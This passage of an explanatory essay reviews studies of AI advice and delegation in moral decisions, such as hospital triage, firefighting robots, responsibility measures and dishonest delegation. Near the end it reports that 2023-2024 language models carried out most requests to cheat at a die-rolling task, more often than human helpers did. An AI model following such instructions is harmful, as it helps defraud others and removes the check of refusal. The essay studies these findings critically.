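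### Saying "I don't know"

The doctor can still admit doubt when an adviser never does, for example by asking a colleague, but advice may make this less likely. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), 3,132 people took part in five experiments with no moral content. They answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, so almost all the results belong in the bottom row of the two-by-two table.

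In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. The gap was larger in the second experiment, at 44% compared with 3%.

The later experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The results below are from the fourth experiment, which reminded people of these terms at every question.

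| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

When money was at stake, people with the AI declined to answer more often and got more answers right. They also consulted it slightly less, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But they still did far worse than people without it. Under the payment rule, someone with average results would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI and 3 cents without it, while someone who declined every question would lose nothing.

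When no money was at stake, the AI cut the share of right answers from 28% to 11%. Some people must therefore have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out, rather than using the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake averaged 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it. When the advice appeared automatically, without people having to ask for it, only 1% of answers were "I don't know" or similar, compared with 35% without the advice.

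This was a harsh test because most people have good reason to expect an AI to know what colour a football shirt is, and participants had no easy way to discover that this one was unreliable. Nearly all the advice was wrong, so the experiment also can't measure how well people tell right advice from wrong, which would require plenty of both. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people would decline so rarely if the advice were usually correct.

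It is also unclear whether higher stakes would protect a patient. Small payments made people rely on the AI less, whereas in *Raising the Stakes* people with more to lose tended to defer more to incorrect advice. The experiments suggest a particular danger in deciding who gets the last bed, though no one has tested this. A doctor who might recognise a near tie and call a colleague without the AI might never notice that the case was close with a confident recommendation on the screen. The decision would be faster, but only because the doctor skipped a conversation that the case deserved.

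### The artificial moral adviser

The philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu have proposed a machine designed to give better moral advice than people usually get. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, explain how it would work. The user first tells the software their moral principles. It then gathers the relevant facts and works out what those principles require, so its advice takes the form "if these are your principles then you ought to do x". It has no emotions or favourites, and always gives the same advice in the same circumstances. Moral experts set some limits on the advice, such as a ban on recommending murder or theft, but the user still makes the decision.

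The doctor with one bed would tell the adviser in advance how much weight to give youth relative to fitness. During the shift, the adviser would check both patients' records and recommend whichever patient the doctor's principles favoured. This would save time when the doctor is busiest, and protect the decision from tiredness or the way the case was presented. Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that the advice would make people reflect. If someone says they want to be more altruistic, the adviser might recommend giving away most of their spare income, and they would then have to reconsider either their spending or their principle.

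Liu and colleagues object that this misunderstands how people make moral judgements. Most people work out what matters partly in response to the situation, and their values shift with experience, so they have no fixed set of principles to enter into a machine. This may be why the triage simulation's short questions about values failed to produce decisions that fitted the participants' preferences.

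A defender could answer that the adviser should correct this instability, since two similar patients shouldn't get different care because the doctor slept badly. Liu and colleagues reply that flexibility is useful because it lets people respond to things they hadn't foreseen. Both points seem right, but a machine with a fixed list of principles can't distinguish a doctor who departs from them because of tiredness from one who has noticed something new.

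Another objection is that deciding whether to accept moral advice is itself a moral judgement, open to the same biases that the adviser was meant to remove. Liu and colleagues expect people to accept advice that suits them and reject the rest, so the advice would only reinforce their existing views. The donation experiment fits this objection well, because the AI mostly endorsed what people were already doing. However, almost half of the cadets changed their answer after advice that went against the group's initial leaning, which fits the objection less well.

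The most basic objection is an old philosophical one, the problem of the criterion. To tell good moral advice from bad, users must already know what good moral advice is, and if they know that, they hardly need the adviser. If this were always true, nobody could achieve the scores in the last row of the table, where the doctor follows most of the right advice and little of the wrong.

But people can often recognise a good point that they would not have thought of. A doctor who has misread a patient's fitness, or who decided an identical case the opposite way yesterday, can see the mistake as soon as someone points it out. The objection is much stronger when the doctor has all the facts and must decide how much weight to give youth relative to fitness, because nothing on the screen can then be used to check the recommendation.

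Lara and Deckers, whose work Liu and colleagues discuss, object instead that an adviser that hands over conclusions leaves the user to decide only whether to obey, and that people who stop practising moral judgement may get worse at it. They propose a machine that, more like Socrates, helps the user think by asking questions. It might ask the doctor whether they would decide the same way if the patients' ages were reversed, or what they would tell the family of the patient who goes without. Liu and colleagues think this would better suit anyone who wants to improve their moral judgement and not just get the right answer today.

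None of the experiments described here tested such an adviser. Ng and colleagues found that people who thought of reasons became more sensitive to moral norms, which offers some indirect support. But questions, like answers, can steer people. A machine that always asks how many years of life each patient stands to gain pushes the doctor towards the younger one. The Hong Kong chatbot also steered its users through conversation, and they seem not to have noticed.

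Questions also take time. If each patient needed a conversation as long as the average AI chat about the donation, a doctor seeing 16 patients in a shift would spend more than an hour talking to the machine. Having one long conversation before the shift would spare patients the wait, but the doctor would then be relying on values stated in advance, which is what Liu and colleagues objected to.

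## Leaving easy cases to the machine and hard cases to people

Discussing every patient would take more time than most cases warrant. In the triage experiment, dividing the cases between doctor and machine led to the best guideline compliance. This division would also save discussion time for the difficult cases, but only if those are the ones that reach the doctor.

### How the machine sorts the cases

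In dynamic allocation, the machine sorts the cases as they come up:

1. It rates how morally sensitive a decision is, using facts about the situation.
2. If the rating is no higher than a set threshold, the machine decides.
3. If the rating is above the threshold, the machine passes the decision to the person.
4. The person can override the allocation, either by taking a decision back or by handing one over.

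Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, built a system like this for a simulated firefighting robot. Experts from the Rotterdam Fire Brigade told them which facts matter most in four kinds of decision. Then 54 people rated the moral sensitivity of example situations from 0 to 6, and the researchers fitted a formula to the ratings for each kind of decision.

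One of the four decisions is whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim. Its rating starts at 6.47 and falls by 0.05 for every minute that the building can still burn before it collapses. It falls by another 1.91 if the temperature is below a safety limit, and by 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. For a victim far from the source in a building above the safety limit, the formula gives these results:

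| Minutes until collapse | Rating | With a threshold of 3.5 | With a threshold of 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.47 | Robot decides | Robot decides |
| 40 | 4.47 | Person decides | Robot decides |
| 20 | 5.47 | Person decides | Person decides |

The researchers also asked the 54 people how comfortable they would feel if the robot made each decision. On average, people went from comfortable to uncomfortable at a rating of 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues treated this as the appropriate threshold and tested one robot with a threshold of 3.5 and another with a threshold of 5.0.

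### What it costs to move the threshold

A lower threshold takes up more of the person's time, and a higher one makes it more likely that nobody sees a sensitive case. Suppose a machine rates 100 cases, and a person ought to decide 20 of them. The ratings are good but not perfect, and the person spends three minutes on each case they decide (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Cases the person decides | Person's time | Sensitive cases the machine keeps |
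|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 15 | 45 minutes | 10 |
| 4.2 | 35 | 105 minutes | 4 |
| 3.5 | 65 | 195 minutes | 1 |
| None (manual decisions) | 100 | 300 minutes | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 5.0 to 4.2 sends the person six additional sensitive cases and adds an hour of work, or ten minutes per sensitive case. Lowering it further adds half an hour for each of the next three sensitive cases and an hour and three-quarters for the last one, because nearly all the other cases sent with it are routine.

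The same trade-off exists outside ethics. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about AI agents in companies, describes it as a trade-off between the share of cases a system handles and its error rate on those cases. In an environmental application, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reports that the share of cases passed to people rose from 1.7% to 44% as the assumed cost of a miss increased. When that cost was low, human review cost slightly more than the errors it prevented. When it was twice as high, passing some cases to people cost 19% less than full automation.

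Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, gives a rule for moderating online comments. If *p* is the probability that a comment is toxic, leaving it up has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of missing a toxic comment. Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of removing a harmless one, and asking a person has a fixed cost. The system picks the option with the lowest expected cost. If a miss costs 10, a wrongful removal 4 and a human decision 1, a person should see every comment with a *p* between 0.10 and 0.75. If a miss costs 20, the lower limit falls to 0.05.

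The rule is harder to apply to a moral disagreement. Yadav uses the share of human raters who call a comment toxic as the probability, but points out that an even split means people's values differ, not that the machine has a 50% chance of being wrong. If half of doctors would give the last bed to the younger patient, it is unclear how bad a mistake would be, because nobody has established which choice is the mistake.

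The best threshold may also change during a shift. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) recommends adjusting a machine's autonomy to urgency and workload. If a hospital did this by raising the threshold whenever the queue grew, it would let the doctor keep up. But beds are scarcest when the queue is long, so this would leave more of the sensitive cases to the machine just as they became more common.

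### Two firefighting robots

Verhagen and colleagues tested their robots with 72 people, most of them aged 25 to 34. Participants supervised a robot as it searched a burning building with 14 offices, and had at most 15 minutes before the building collapsed. They or the robot had to decide on rescues by firefighters, and also whether to keep searching or fight the fire, whether to evacuate victims or put out the flames first, and whether to send firefighters to find the source of the fire.

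Every participant worked with both robots, and the researchers varied the order, so practice is a much smaller problem than in the triage experiment. The less autonomous robot, with the threshold of 3.5, passed 71% of decisions to the participant, and the more autonomous one passed 19%.

| | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 | Yes |
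| Trust in the robot's ability (0 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.65 | No |
| Meaningful human control (0 to 100%) | 51% | 47% | Yes |

Participants also agreed more with how the less autonomous robot allocated decisions, and they overrode it less often.

The difference in control is small and comes partly from the scoring. A participant's score was the lowest of five components: felt control, knowledge of the situation, understanding of the robot, appropriate use of the override, and a sense of moral responsibility. Participants lost points for override use if they let the robot keep a decision rated 4.2 or higher. Only the more autonomous robot ever kept such decisions, so participants could lose these points only with that robot. Override use was the lowest component in 19% of scores for the more autonomous robot and 1% for the less autonomous one.

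The experiment provides little evidence about the time and effort involved. Most participants used about 14 minutes, or 94% of the time allowed, but the paper does not compare times between the robots, and the researchers did not measure workload directly. Felt control, which included questions about time pressure and keeping an overview, was the lowest component in 26% of scores with the less autonomous robot and 12% with the more autonomous one. Verhagen and colleagues attribute this to the greater mental demands of making more decisions.

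The experiment also did not test whether more human involvement led to better moral decisions. The number of victims rescued did not clearly differ between the robots, but most participants rescued everyone, which left little room for improvement.

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement, but participants' answers about which robot they would choose give this only modest support. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference between the robots. Of those, 22 preferred the less autonomous one, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference. Nearly half of the participants did not notice whether a robot was leaving them most of the decisions or fewer than a fifth, which is also worrying because they would probably not notice a badly chosen threshold either.

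### Explaining the consequences

Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation whenever a robot allocated a decision. All three gave the situation, the options, the sensitivity rating and who would decide. The first added nothing, the second showed how much each fact had contributed to the rating, and the third showed the possible good and bad consequences of both options.

The kind of explanation had no clear effect on trust or the control score, but people who saw the consequences took more decisions back from the robot. With the more autonomous robot, they did so increasingly often as the rating rose above 4.1, while the other two groups showed no such increase. One participant explained taking a decision back: "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions".

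The overall link between explanations and overriding was weak (0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1). The researchers also wrote the consequences by hand before the experiment, whereas a hospital's machine would have to generate them for each patient. If the machine missed what made a case sensitive, its list of consequences would probably omit it too.

### Advice compared with a veto

People who can override a machine have a kind of veto over it. Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, tested whether people treat an expert differently when it decides subject to their veto and when it only advises them. The 428 participants played drone operators. In one scenario, toxic gas was spreading from a factory and they could deliver masks to only one of three places:

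- an 83% chance of saving 34 people
- a 51% chance of saving 87 people
- a 48% chance of saving 92 people

The first option is the most likely to succeed, but it would save 28 people on average, compared with about 44 for each of the other two. Other participants had to shoot down a terrorist's drone where it would kill as few people as possible. They had 30 seconds for each decision, and made four with a human expert and four with an AI. Half the recommendations favoured the safest option and half the best average result, so none was clearly bad.

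Whether the expert advised or decided had no significant effect on people's trust or on how often they accepted the expert's choice. Tolmeijer and colleagues think the two arrangements were too similar to produce a difference. In both, the expert's choice stood unless participants changed it, and participants knew they were responsible for the outcome. A machine that decides most cases while the person attends to something else would differ more from one that only advises.

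The type of expert mattered more:

| | AI expert | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | 5.36 | 5.11 |
| Trust in ability | 5.66 | 5.15 |
| Moral trust | 4.46 | 5.00 |
| Responsibility for harm (1 to 7) | 2.64 | 4.39 |
| Participants who chose differently, first decision | 52% | 50% |
| Participants who chose differently, fourth decision | 38% | 43% |

Participants held the AI's programmer (3.69) and seller (3.81) more responsible than the AI itself. They felt equally responsible with either expert, and the type of arrangement had a negligible effect on how responsible they held the programmer.

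The paper concludes that people came to rely slightly more on the AI than on the human expert in the third and fourth decisions. The figures behind this conclusion are hard to reconcile. In the second decision, people departed from the AI's choice more often than from the expert's (55% to 49%). The paper attributes that gap to chance, yet treats a smaller gap in the fourth decision as highly significant.

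Participants rejected between 38% and 55% of the experts' choices, so they were not just accepting whatever they saw. However, the researchers excluded 47 people, a tenth of those who had got that far, for failing to decide in time. The analysis therefore left out the people for whom a veto would have failed, because a machine that acts unless someone vetoes it will go ahead when the person runs out of time.

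Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend that, when time is short, the machine show which value guided its choice, such as saving as many people as possible on average. The person can then judge that value without repeating the calculation. They also suggest that, when there is more time, the machine could flag likely biases in the person's thinking, such as looking only at the numbers and neglecting someone's rights.

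### When people choose what to delegate

The person could also decide which cases to leave to the machine. Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*, asked 43 people to make 108 choices between automatic and manual delivery of a package in a warehouse, a city or a hospital. Manual delivery never failed. Automatic delivery was 60%, 80% or 100% reliable, and paid more if it succeeded. The researchers set the profits so that neither option was much better on average.

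People chose the machine in 54% of cases overall, but much less often when an accident could injure someone:

| What an accident could harm | Delegated to the machine |
|---|---|
| Only the machine | 64% |
| Other people's property | 73% |
| People | 36% |
| People and property | 42% |

Reliability had an even stronger effect. People delegated 27% of tasks to a machine that was 60% reliable and 89% to one that never failed. The setting mattered little, with 52% delegated in the hospital and 56% in the warehouse. In interviews, participants said that no amount of money could justify injuring someone.

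Participants sorted cases quickly, taking 3.4 seconds on average when the machine was fully reliable and about 5 seconds otherwise. The level of risk to people changed their choices but had no clear effect on how long they took. Participants may have been following a simple rule, such as keeping control whenever someone could get hurt.

Such a rule would not help in an emergency unit, where every decision could harm someone. A doctor would have to read the patients' records to look for conflicting values. The five seconds also covered only the choice of who should do the task. Participants did not have to carry out the deliveries they kept, so the experiment does not show whether delegating saved time overall.

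### Is the sorting itself a moral judgement?

The main objection to dynamic allocation is that a machine can't tell easy cases from hard ones without making a moral judgement. If it isn't fit to decide the hard cases, there is little reason to trust it to recognise them.

The firefighting formulas contain several judgements of this kind. In the decision whether to keep searching or fight the fire, one known victim adds 4.63 points and several add 4.65, so the number of people in danger makes almost no difference. Someone who thinks numbers matter morally would rate those situations differently. The rescue formula includes nothing about who the victim is. The threshold of 4.2 is also a judgement, and Verhagen and colleagues accept that it is subjective, because no fact determines when a person should take over. People's comfort is an odd standard too, since they may feel comfortable with a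 decision only because they have overlooked what is wrong with it.

A machine could instead hand people the cases where its confidence is low, but these may not be the cases people find hard. Yadav tested an inexpensive model on 142,658 online comments that people had already rated. The model's confidence had almost no relation to how much the raters disagreed (a correlation of −0.04). When it gave a comment a 97% chance of being toxic, on average only 49% of raters had called it toxic. The language models that chose between kidney patients had a similar weakness, as they hardly ever flipped a coin, even in close cases.

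Yadav found an easy partial remedy, which was to count the model's low-confidence answers to narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was a threat or an insult. The more of these there were, the more people tended to disagree about the comment, with a correlation of 0.60. The count did not help with specialised models, whose confidence already tracked disagreement, and it was worse than the model's ordinary confidence at identifying the most harmful mistakes. A hospital would have to decide whether to send doctors the cases people disagree about or the cases where an error does most harm.

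Recognising a hard case is easier than resolving it, which answers part of the objection. A nurse may see at once that two patients have competing claims to a bed without knowing who should get it. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues that most tests of AI models present moral dilemmas with the relevant facts already picked out, so they can't show whether a model would find those facts by itself. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests this by adding irrelevant details to cases, and reports more optimistic results than earlier work. However, it measures whether a model picks out the same features with and without those details, so a model that overlooked the same important fact both times would do well.

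### Safeguards and their costs

A cautious threshold allows for some errors in the ratings but takes more human time. It works best when the ratings are only slightly wrong. If the machine has no information about what makes a case sensitive, it may rate the case at 1, and even a threshold of 2 would not send it to a person. The extra cases also have to wait for someone to decide them. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) warns that passing cases to people can create new problems of fairness and workload, depending on whose cases they are. In a hospital, patients with unusual circumstances might regularly wait longest.

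Random checks can reveal sensitive cases that the machine rates far too low. A system that gets human feedback only on the cases it passes on, like the one in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), learns nothing directly about its mistakes on the rest. In the invented example with a threshold of 4.2, about 6% of the cases that the machine keeps are sensitive. Someone would have to check about 48 of the kept cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one sensitive case, which would take nearly two and a half hours at three minutes each. With a threshold of 3.5, it would take about 104 checks and more than five hours, because the mistakes are rarer. If the machine has already acted, the checks can only help later patients, and the checker can also be wrong.

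A person can override the machine in time to correct a mistake, but only if they are watching. When the more autonomous firefighting robot kept decisions rated 4.2 or higher, participants took back just 27% of them on average, and this varied widely from person to person. At that rate, a doctor using the threshold of 5.0 in the invented example would recover about three of the ten sensitive cases that the machine kept. The doctor would have to watch all 85 of the machine's cases to do this, as most of the professionals in the triage interviews felt they had to. That would use up some of the time that dividing the cases was meant to save.

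Stress makes the override less dependable. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that people under pressure may hand their moral responsibility to a system that seems objective. Neerincx and colleagues argue that control depends on both who decides and how much time people have to judge, and they recommend planning in advance when a person can step in. For example, a machine could hold each intensive-care decision for 30 seconds before acting on it. This would give the doctor a real chance to object, but every patient on the machine's list would wait 30 seconds longer, including the easy cases.

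## Responsibility as a possible return on the extra effort

Suppose a hospital's machine waits 30 seconds before acting on each intensive-care decision, and the doctor checks every case during the wait but almost never objects. The patients get nearly the same beds as under full automation, but later. The hospital might still think the wait worthwhile, because a person can then answer for each decision.

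In *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) write that answering for a decision can mean justifying it, amending it or bearing the consequences. They argue that responsibility cannot rest with an algorithm, which is neither autonomous nor conscious.

Some parts of responsibility take much more work than others. To justify giving the last bed to the 30-year-old, a doctor has to understand the case. To amend the decision, the doctor has to notice the problem while the decision can still be changed. But to bear the consequences, the doctor only needs to have their name on a form. So if a doctor clicks "accept" without reading the advice, the hospital has someone to punish but no one who can explain or correct the decision.

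Full automation also leaves someone to answer for the machine, such as the manager who set its values. The manager can justify the rules and change them for later patients. However, Bellenguez and colleagues point out that designers have to think in general rules, while people who decide real cases learn about exceptions that nobody can fully write down in advance. In their main example, an algorithm plans the shortest delivery route and ignores where the driver would like to stop for lunch. They also warn that designers and users may each assume that a problem is the other's responsibility. So there is a case for having a person review each decision, provided that they consider it carefully.

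### Three senses of responsibility

Someone may feel responsible for an outcome, be held responsible for it by others, or have influenced it. Each can happen without the others. A doctor may feel responsible for a death nobody could have prevented, and a court may blame a nurse for a decision the machine effectively made. An engineer who chose the machine's threshold may affect thousands of patients without feeling responsible or being blamed.

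*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes a person's role responsibility (their duties) from their causal responsibility (their actual contribution to the outcome). People can have a duty but not the authority to carry it out. Even with full authority, they may contribute very little. For example, a doctor who is free to overrule a machine, but knows nothing about the patient except what the machine displays, has no good basis for overruling it.

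The hospital can fairly hold someone responsible only if that person has real influence over the decision. The person also needs to feel responsible. *Rethinking personhood and agency* notes that people who feel less responsible for an outcome are often more willing to tolerate harm, so a doctor who no longer feels responsible may not bother to use the influence they have.

### Measuring a person's influence

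Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure influence by how far a person's choices are unpredictable to someone who knows the machine's recommendations:

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

- X is the person's choice, and Y is the machine's recommendation.
- H(X) is the entropy of the choice, which is how uncertain an observer would be about it without seeing the recommendation. If each option has a probability *p*, then H(X) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. This is 1 bit for two equally likely options and 0 if the person always chooses the same one.
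- H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen the recommendation.

The result is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the choice, and 1 if the choice is independent of it.

Suppose that an accurate machine recommends intensive care for 50 patients and the ward for another 50, and that the doctor follows 49 of the 50 recommendations of each kind (the numbers are invented). The doctor ends up sending 50 patients to each place, so H(X) is 1 bit. An observer who knows the recommendation can predict the choice 98% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.98 log₂ 0.98 + 0.02 log₂ 0.02), or 0.14 bits, so the doctor's responsibility is 14%. The table gives the result for other doctors working with the same machine, if they follow both kinds of recommendation equally often:

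| Recommendations the doctor follows | Doctor's responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 98% | 14% |
| 100% | 0% |

The doctor with 14% departed from the machine in only two cases out of 100, so these percentages are not shares of decisions. They also don't measure how much thought went into the choices. A doctor who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%, while one who studied every patient and agreed with the machine each time would score 0. A doctor with a low score may therefore still be able to justify the decisions.

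The measure is an average over many cases, and Douer and Meyer do not offer it as a way to judge a single event. For single events, they describe an older model that gives each person a responsibility score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the person's action decisive. If three doctors all vote for the same patient, one of them would have to switch before another's vote could decide the result, so N is 1 and each doctor is 50% responsible. If a single doctor approves a recommendation they could have refused, their action is already decisive, so N is 0 and they are 100% responsible.

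The same doctor can therefore be 14% responsible for a long run of decisions and 100% responsible for the one that went wrong. A court that looks only at the bad case will see someone who could have stopped it, and may not ask whether the doctor had any reason to think this case was different from the rest.

### Influence that makes decisions worse

Douer and Meyer tested their measure on 60 students in Tel Aviv, who played factory inspectors. Each item was a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. The students saw each item alongside a red or green signal from a machine, then accepted or rejected it. For half of the students, the two kinds of rectangle were so similar that someone using the best strategy without the machine would get only about 69% right. For the other half, that figure was about 87%. Every student worked with both a weak machine, which was right 69% of the time,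 and a strong one, which was right 87% of the time.

In the table, the ideal share is the responsibility of someone who combined their own information with the machine's as well as possible.

| | Ideal share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Weak student, weak machine | 69% | 77% |
| Weak student, strong machine | 12% | 46% |
| Strong student, weak machine | 87% | 85% |
| Strong student, strong machine | 47% | 60% |

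Weak students contributed far more than they should have when they worked with the strong machine. Even with its help, they distinguished defective items from intact ones less well than the machine did alone, and would have done better to copy its signal every time. A hospital in this position that kept human influence over its decisions would make more mistakes as well as spend more time.

A second experiment gave 30 weak students a strong machine that weighted the two kinds of mistake differently than they did. The machine caught almost every defective item but also flagged 65% of the intact ones. The students' ideal share was now 73%, and their actual share was 85%. Even a person with poor information can contribute a lot when the machine's weights differ from theirs. This experiment may be closer to the last-bed case, where a machine could estimate survival far better than the doctor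 and still give youth a weight that the doctor rejects.

Students' average ratings of their own contribution closely tracked their measured responsibility across the six conditions in the two experiments (a correlation of 0.94). However, the rating questions were mostly about how much students had relied on the machine. When asked whether a human "remains responsible" for the process, weak students with the strong machine still gave an average of 4.3 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint. They seem to have thought that people keep some responsibility even when they add very little.

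### Blocking unsafe options

Support can also limit people's choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee an autonomous delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into trouble, such as a camera failure. Six actions then appeared, and the person had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI left all six available for one group and blocked all but four, two or one for the others. The correct action was always available in the first nine videos. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

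People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another.

Speed and accuracy followed the same pattern. People given one action decided faster and crashed the drone less often, while the other three groups did not clearly differ. So the only support that saved time or prevented crashes also made people feel less responsible.

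Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. Their results show that removing options can preserve felt responsibility, but not that it helps, since people with two actions did no better than people with six. They also warn against pseudo-choices, where the alternative is one nobody would sensibly pick. Rejecting every action was probably a pseudo-choice, and participants did it in under 2% of decisions.

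People can feel more responsible for an outcome without having more influence over it. None of the available actions could have prevented the final crash, but people who had at least two to choose from felt more responsible than those who had one. A hospital could likewise make doctors feel more responsible by adding options that make no difference to the patient.

The experiment's findings on how people judged the AI are less clear. According to the abstract, the AI's perceived responsibility did not change between groups, but the results section shows a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. Judgements of the developer did not differ significantly.

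Advice can make people feel less responsible even when it leaves every option open, as it did slightly among Salatino's cadets and officers. In *Split-Second Decisions*, military participants also felt less responsible when they worked with an AI, but their sense of responsibility seemed to adjust when the AI made mistakes. Mistakes would be harder to notice in the last-bed case.

Other people can also hold a human less responsible for a decision when AI is more involved. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, 300 people read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. As involvement rose from low to high, the responsibility they attributed to the human fell from 5.56 to 3.87 out of 7, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The scenarios also described how much authority the human had, so readers may have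 assigned the human less responsibility because the human had less control.

### Sharing a selfish decision with a computer

In an experiment with real money, a computer partner had about the same effect on how responsible people felt as a human partner did. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) gave people in Jena a choice between a fair split and a selfish one. The fair split paid everyone €10, while the selfish one paid €12 to whoever was deciding and €2 to the recipient, who had no say.

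Some participants decided alone. Others shared the decision with another person, and the selfish split took effect only if both chose it. A third group shared it with a computer that made selfish choices as often as people had in an earlier round. Someone else still received the computer's share of the money, so the payoffs were the same as with a human partner. The experiment involved 399 people, including recipients, and about 60 people made decisions in each arrangement.

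The table compares average ratings on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Responsibility for the outcome | Guilt if the selfish split took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone, compared with sharing with a person | 14 points higher (8 to 20) | 5 points higher (−6 to 16) |
| Sharing with a computer, compared with sharing with a person | 2 points lower (−9 to 4) | 1 point higher (−10 to 12) |

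Kirchkamp and Strobel summarise this as no effect on responsibility or guilt, but that summary compares people who shared the decision with a computer to people who shared it with a person. People who decided alone felt clearly more responsible than those who shared the decision with a person and, by subtraction, about 16 points more responsible than those who shared it with a computer. The result therefore doesn't show that a doctor who shares decisions with a machine will feel as responsible as one who decides alone.

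Guilt did not clearly differ between the arrangements. Selfish choices were least common among people deciding alone and most common among those with a human partner, but these differences could be due to chance.

The computer was unusually simple, and participants knew that it behaved like earlier human players. They could also guarantee a fair result by choosing the fair split. A doctor working with a complex machine may have neither advantage.

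### How the form of instruction affects cheating

The participants in Jena still made their own choice alongside the computer. When people hand over the whole task, how they give the instructions may affect what they feel able to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a die-rolling task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so the honest total of 35 paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60.

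In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways:

| How people reported | What they did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Entered each roll | 95% |
| Machine with rules | Stated what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine with training data | Picked one of three sets of examples for it to learn from | About 50% |
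| Machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the differences to how bad people feel about cheating. Someone who writes the rule "if I roll a 1, report a 6" has spelled out a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can let the machine work out how to get the money and tell themselves they never asked it to lie. Even people who wrote explicit rules cheated more than those who reported their rolls themselves, which the researchers had not expected. A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, had similar results.

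The figure for the dial needs some care because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. People who set it at random would also have been scored as honest about 14% of the time. However, the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

The form of instruction also seems to matter more than whether the helper is a machine. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for machines and those for people. In a tax game, people asked machines to declare 83% of their income and human helpers to declare 85%, a small but significant difference.

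Human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60% to 95%. A doctor may refuse a manager's unethical instruction, and full automation removes that check unless the machine can refuse too.

A hospital that automates triage must also choose how to instruct the system. With a dial from "follow the guidelines" to "keep beds free", a manager could deny people care without saying who. A rule such as "when two beds are left, send patients over 70 to the ward" takes longer to write, but the manager can see what it requires, and others can demand a justification.

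In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with two of the researchers, Köbis suggests limiting vague, goal-only instructions in fields such as healthcare and keeping records of what people delegate. Rahwan warns that a record of someone typing "maximize my profit" would not show whether they meant the machine to cheat. Köbis also describes follow-up work in which explaining how the system worked did not reduce misuse, but changing the label from "maximize profit" to "maximize cheating" did.

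Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether delegation makes people more selfish. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave the recipient less, even though generous people were more likely to involve it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite effect in a game where a group faces a shared risk. An emergency unit has some features of both situations, since a bed given to one patient is unavailable to another, but everyone benefits if some beds stay free.

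### The moral crumple zone

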